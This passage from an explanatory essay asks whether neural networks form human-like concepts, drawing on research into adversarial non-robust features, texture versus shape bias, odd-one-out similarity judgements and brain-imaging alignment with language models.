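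People also differ in how finely they divide the same domain, as the studies of colour names show, so this variation does not make the units unlike human concepts. A model without a UK unit may still recognise London, just as CLIP recognises San Francisco without a dedicated unit.

The units also group places differently from ordinary categories. The Europe unit fires for the names of European cities. People likewise consider Los Angeles part of the United States, but the general United States unit mostly stays inactive when a narrower one, such as the West Coast unit, applies.

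### Networks can agree on patterns that people cannot see

*Universality* is the idea that different networks learn the same features. Even if the features that many networks learn are part of the world's real structure, people may not learn them too. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas et al., 2019) gives the best-known reason for this doubt.

Researchers changed the pixels of every photograph in a training set very slightly, so that an ordinary classifier misidentified what it showed. For example, a photograph of a dog still looked like a dog to a person, but the classifier called it a cat, and the researchers labelled it "cat". They then trained a new classifier from scratch on these altered pictures and tested it on unaltered photographs.

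On CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten categories, the new classifier was right about 63 per cent of the time when the new labels were random. If the changes were meaningless noise, it should have done no better than guessing, which would score 10 per cent. In a harder version, all the pictures in a category got the same wrong label, so anything a person could see in the training pictures pointed to the wrong answer. The classifier still scored about 44 per cent.

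The altered pixels must therefore have contained patterns that are correlated with cats in ordinary photographs. Ilyas and colleagues call these non-robust features, because a tiny change to the picture can reverse them. They argue that such features are properties of the data, so different classifiers trained on similar data will tend to learn the same ones. This would explain why a picture altered to fool one network often fools another with a different design. As they expected, the designs that learned best from the altered pictures were also the most easily fooled by pictures made to fool the original classifier.

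Later work found limits to this agreement. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) compared networks trained in different ways, including classification with labels and methods that use no labels. Non-robust features that were useful to networks trained in one way were much less useful to networks trained in another, and altered pictures that fooled one kind of network hardly affected another kind. A pattern that helps with only one task is unlikely to be part of the world's basic structure.

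*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) used classifiers trained to resist small changes to pictures, which made them rely more on features that survive those changes. Pictures altered to fool a slightly resistant classifier also fooled ordinary classifiers of other designs more often than pictures altered to fool an ordinary one. The increase was dramatic when the aim was to produce a particular wrong answer. People must also rely on features that survive small changes, since these changes don't fool them, but the classifiers' features are not necessarily the same ones.

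Agreement between networks is more informative when the networks have less in common. Two classifiers trained on ImageNet may agree because both learned to sort the same photographs, but a shared training task is less likely to explain agreement among a classifier, a generator and a model trained without labels.

### Texture and shape

Networks can also weigh visible features differently from people. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos and colleagues (2019) made pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time, compared with about 22 per cent for ResNet-50.

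The training pictures mattered as well as the network's design. When the team trained the same network on photographs repainted in the styles of various paintings, so that texture no longer helped identify the object, its shape bias rose to about 81 per cent. A larger network trained on far more pictures can reach a similar level without repainting. Dehghani and colleagues (2023) reported 87 per cent for an image model with 22 billion weights.

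*Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (Gavrikov et al., 2025) tested models that combine an image encoder with a language model. These favoured shape over texture more than their image encoders did alone, although none favoured it as consistently as people do. Rewording the question also changed this preference, so the image encoder alone doesn't determine it. It was often easier to push a model towards texture than towards shape.

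Burgert and colleagues (2025) also disputed the original diagnosis, objecting that a forced choice between two cues shows which one a network favours but not how much it depends on each. They removed one cue at a time (shape, texture or colour) from pictures and concluded that networks like ResNet-50 rely mainly on *local* shape, meaning the outlines of small parts. That would still differ from people's use of the whole outline, but it would fit better with the wheel, window and curve detectors in InceptionV1.

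### Is there a valley?

McDougall's reply to results like these is that the networks are in a "valley of confused abstractions". The phrase comes from a curve Chris Olah drew of how easy models are to understand as they become more capable. On the curve, very simple models are easy to understand, and stronger ones are harder because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and use confused ones instead. Concepts become clearer as models approach human ability, and may become alien to us beyond it. In McDougall's view, any rise in how understandable models are after the initial drop would be some evidence that networks and people converge.

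He puts three failures in the same valley but gives each a different cause. He attributes mixed units, like the cat-and-car one, to the network being too small. He says texture bias arises because convolution favours repeating patterns, and because classifiers learn from still images while people learned from a moving, three-dimensional world. He attributes adversarial examples to the arrangement of the training data.

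Separating these causes would supply the independent test that the argument lacks, because each predicts a different cure:

- If the problem is size, larger networks trained on the same pictures should agree with people more.
- If it is snapshots, networks trained on video should favour shape more than networks trained on the same number of still frames. McDougall makes roughly this prediction himself.
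- If it is the training data, broader data should help even when the network stays the same size.

Researchers would also have to choose their measures of capability and of agreement before looking at the results.

*Human alignment of neural network representations* (Muttenthaler et al., 2023) compared many image models with human judgements of similarity. Model size and architecture made almost no difference to how closely the models matched people, while the training data and training task mattered much more. The gains in shape bias are consistent with this, but the 22-billion-weight model was both larger and trained on more data, so its result can't show which of the two caused the gain.

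McDougall concedes that adversarial examples are a problem that more data alone probably won't solve. He agrees with Ilyas and colleagues that making networks robust and interpretable will require people to build human assumptions into the training. If so, networks would become robust and interpretable only because people intervened. This would be useful to engineers, but it would not be the kind of convergence that the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts.

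### The odd-one-out task

Muttenthaler's comparison used a task that both people and networks can do. A participant sees three objects, such as a cat, a dog and a spoon, and picks the one that least belongs. The instructions don't define "belongs", so over many trials the choices show which properties matter to people. THINGS, a collection of pictures of 1,854 everyday objects, allows about 1.06 billion sets of three, which is far too many to test, so researchers fit a model to people's choices on a sample of them.

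The model gives each object a short list of numbers, none of them negative, with one number for each of a few dozen dimensions. The similarity of objects i and j is the sum of the products of their numbers, sᵢⱼ = xᵢ · xⱼ. The probability that a person picks k as the odd one out is then

p = exp(sᵢⱼ) ÷ (exp(sᵢⱼ) + exp(sᵢₖ) + exp(sⱼₖ))

Suppose there are only two dimensions, and the cat and dog are both (2, 0) while the spoon is (0, 2). The cat and dog have a similarity of 4 and the other pairs have 0, so the model predicts that people will pick the spoon about 96 per cent of the time. Fitting starts from random numbers and adjusts them to make people's actual choices more probable. As in a sparse autoencoder, a penalty pushes most of the numbers towards zero, so that each object depends on few dimensions. Someone then names each dimension, for example "animal" or "metal", by looking at the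 objects that score highest on it.

In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du and colleagues (2025) gave the task to chat models, including ChatGPT-3.5, which received the objects as words, and Gemini Pro Vision, which received them as pictures. From 4.7 million judgements they derived 66 dimensions for the 1,854 objects. Most of the dimensions were easy to name, and they grouped the objects much as people do. They also matched patterns of activity in parts of the human brain that respond to faces, bodies and places. Du and colleagues conclude that the models' representations resemble ours in fundamental ways but are not identical.

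The number 66 means little in itself because it depends on how the fitting is done, and the names of the dimensions are based on top-ranked examples. The agreement on groups is more impressive. But three objects drawn at random from 1,854 usually come from very different categories, so a model can do well by distinguishing animals, food and tools. The task is a much weaker test of the boundaries between similar concepts. People agree with one another only about two-thirds of the time, which limits how well any model can do.

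Du's models answered questions in words. Mahner and colleagues (2025), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, instead used the activations of an image classifier, VGG-16. They computed the odd one out from the similarity of these activations, then fitted dimensions to the choices in the same way. Some of the dimensions were semantic, meaning that they concerned what kind of thing an object is, but most of the network's choices depended on visual properties such as shape, colour and texture, whereas people relied mostly on semantic dimensions.

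Many of the network's dimensions seemed easy to name, but when Mahner and colleagues compared them directly with the human dimensions, they found substantial differences in what drove the two sets. The problem with labels therefore also applies to a whole set of concepts. A dimension called "animal" can rank animals highest in both people and networks but rank everything else differently in each.

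Image networks newer than VGG-16 also differ from people. Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* that people organise their knowledge in levels, from fine distinctions such as breeds of dog to broad ones such as living and non-living, and that current image models don't capture all of these levels well. The team trained a "teacher" model to imitate human odd-one-out choices, applied it to a much larger set of pictures, and adjusted several strong image models to match its output. The adjusted models matched people better on other tests of similarity and did better on several ordinary tasks, including some with unfamiliar kinds of pictures.

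These models needed human judgements to arrive at human categories, which suggests that capable learners do not all get there by themselves. But the improvement on other tasks suggests that our way of organising objects is also useful for handling pictures that have nothing to do with human judgements of similarity, and that the networks had missed some of it.

### Brain regions that respond to one concept in several formats

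The concept cells in the medial temporal lobe respond to one subject in several forms. In *Language models align with brain regions that represent concepts across modalities*, Ryskina, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) looked for whole brain regions that do something similar. They used existing scans of 17 people who had thought about 180 concepts, such as *bird* and *emotion*. Each concept appeared in sentences, pictures and clouds of related words.

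A scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels, here 2 millimetres wide. For each voxel, the team listed the average response to every concept in each format and calculated

consistency = [r(sentences, pictures) + r(sentences, clouds) + r(clouds, pictures)] ÷ 3

where r is the correlation between two lists. A voxel that responds strongly to *bird* and weakly to *art* in all three formats gets a high score. Voxels with reliably high scores clustered in three regions of the left hemisphere. One covers parts of the temporal lobe, one lies low in the frontal lobe, and the third is on the underside of the brain, in areas that process vision.

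The team then tried to predict each voxel's response from the activations of 15 language models, 11 of them trained only on text. Across 360 brain areas, the models predicted responses better where consistency was higher. The correlation was 0.79 for sentences and 0.74 for word clouds, but only 0.17 for pictures, because the models that accept pictures also predicted some visual areas that were not consistent. In the third region, more consistent voxels were easier to predict, but the region's response to language made no difference. Ryskina and colleagues take this to suggest that language models may represent meaning independently of its format.

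The trend remained when the team adjusted for noise, which matters because consistent voxels may be less noisy and so easier to predict from anything. A more serious concern is that each picture appeared with the concept's name, so a voxel could be consistent because the participant read the same word every time. The third region's weak response to language is limited evidence against this, because the test subtracted the response to invented words from the response to sentences. An area that recognises strings of letters might respond to both and score close to zero, and this region lies beside an area known for recognising written words. Showing the pictures without labels would have been a better test.

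The study also doesn't show which models are most like people. GPT-2, from 2019, predicted brain activity about as well as much newer models, perhaps because the method chose the best layer of each model for each region. A second analysis compared how different each pair of concepts was in the brain and in a model. All the models did better than chance, but larger ones had no clear advantage. When the team used only text, LLaVA matched the brain about as well as Vicuna, the language model it was built from, so training on pictures had apparently added little to this match.

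### The world, or what people wrote about it

A text-only model that groups objects as people do may have found real structure in the world, or it may have learned the structure from people's descriptions. Du's results don't distinguish these possibilities, because people write about cats and dogs in similar ways for the same reason that they judge them similar. Similar inputs could explain why two systems share a concept, just as different inputs explained why only one system had a concept of blue in the camera example from *Abstractions are not Natural*.

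Two networks independently formed the JavaScript unit, for example, and in the test with code it is one of the most selective units known. But people invented JavaScript, and both networks were trained on a lot of it. Their agreement shows that training finds whatever structure the data contain, including structure that people put there.

The best evidence that shared concepts come from the world is that image models trained without labels or captions agree on things like hands, heads and outlines. People still chose the photographs, but nobody told those models that a hand was a distinct thing. This evidence covers visible parts and surfaces, though, and offers little support for the same conclusion about concepts such as *royal* or *terrorism*. Photographs also contain patterns that people don't use, such as Ilyas's non-robust features, so being in the world isn't enough to make a pattern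 a human concept. To share our concepts, a learner also needs something like our senses and our reasons for telling things apart.

McDougall imagines training one system on English text and another on Chinese. If they formed different concepts, it would be hard to say which were the natural ones, while agreement would at least show that the concepts didn't come from the habits of a single language. For images, researchers could give the odd-one-out task to the two networks needed to settle the origin of the Spider-Man unit, one trained with captions and one without. Results published by Muttenthaler and colleagues in 2023 suggest where the two might differ. The networks they tested represented some human concepts well, including animals and food, but did poorly on objects connected with royalty or sport. Many animals look alike, whereas a crown and a throne look different and are connected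 mostly by what people know and tell one another.
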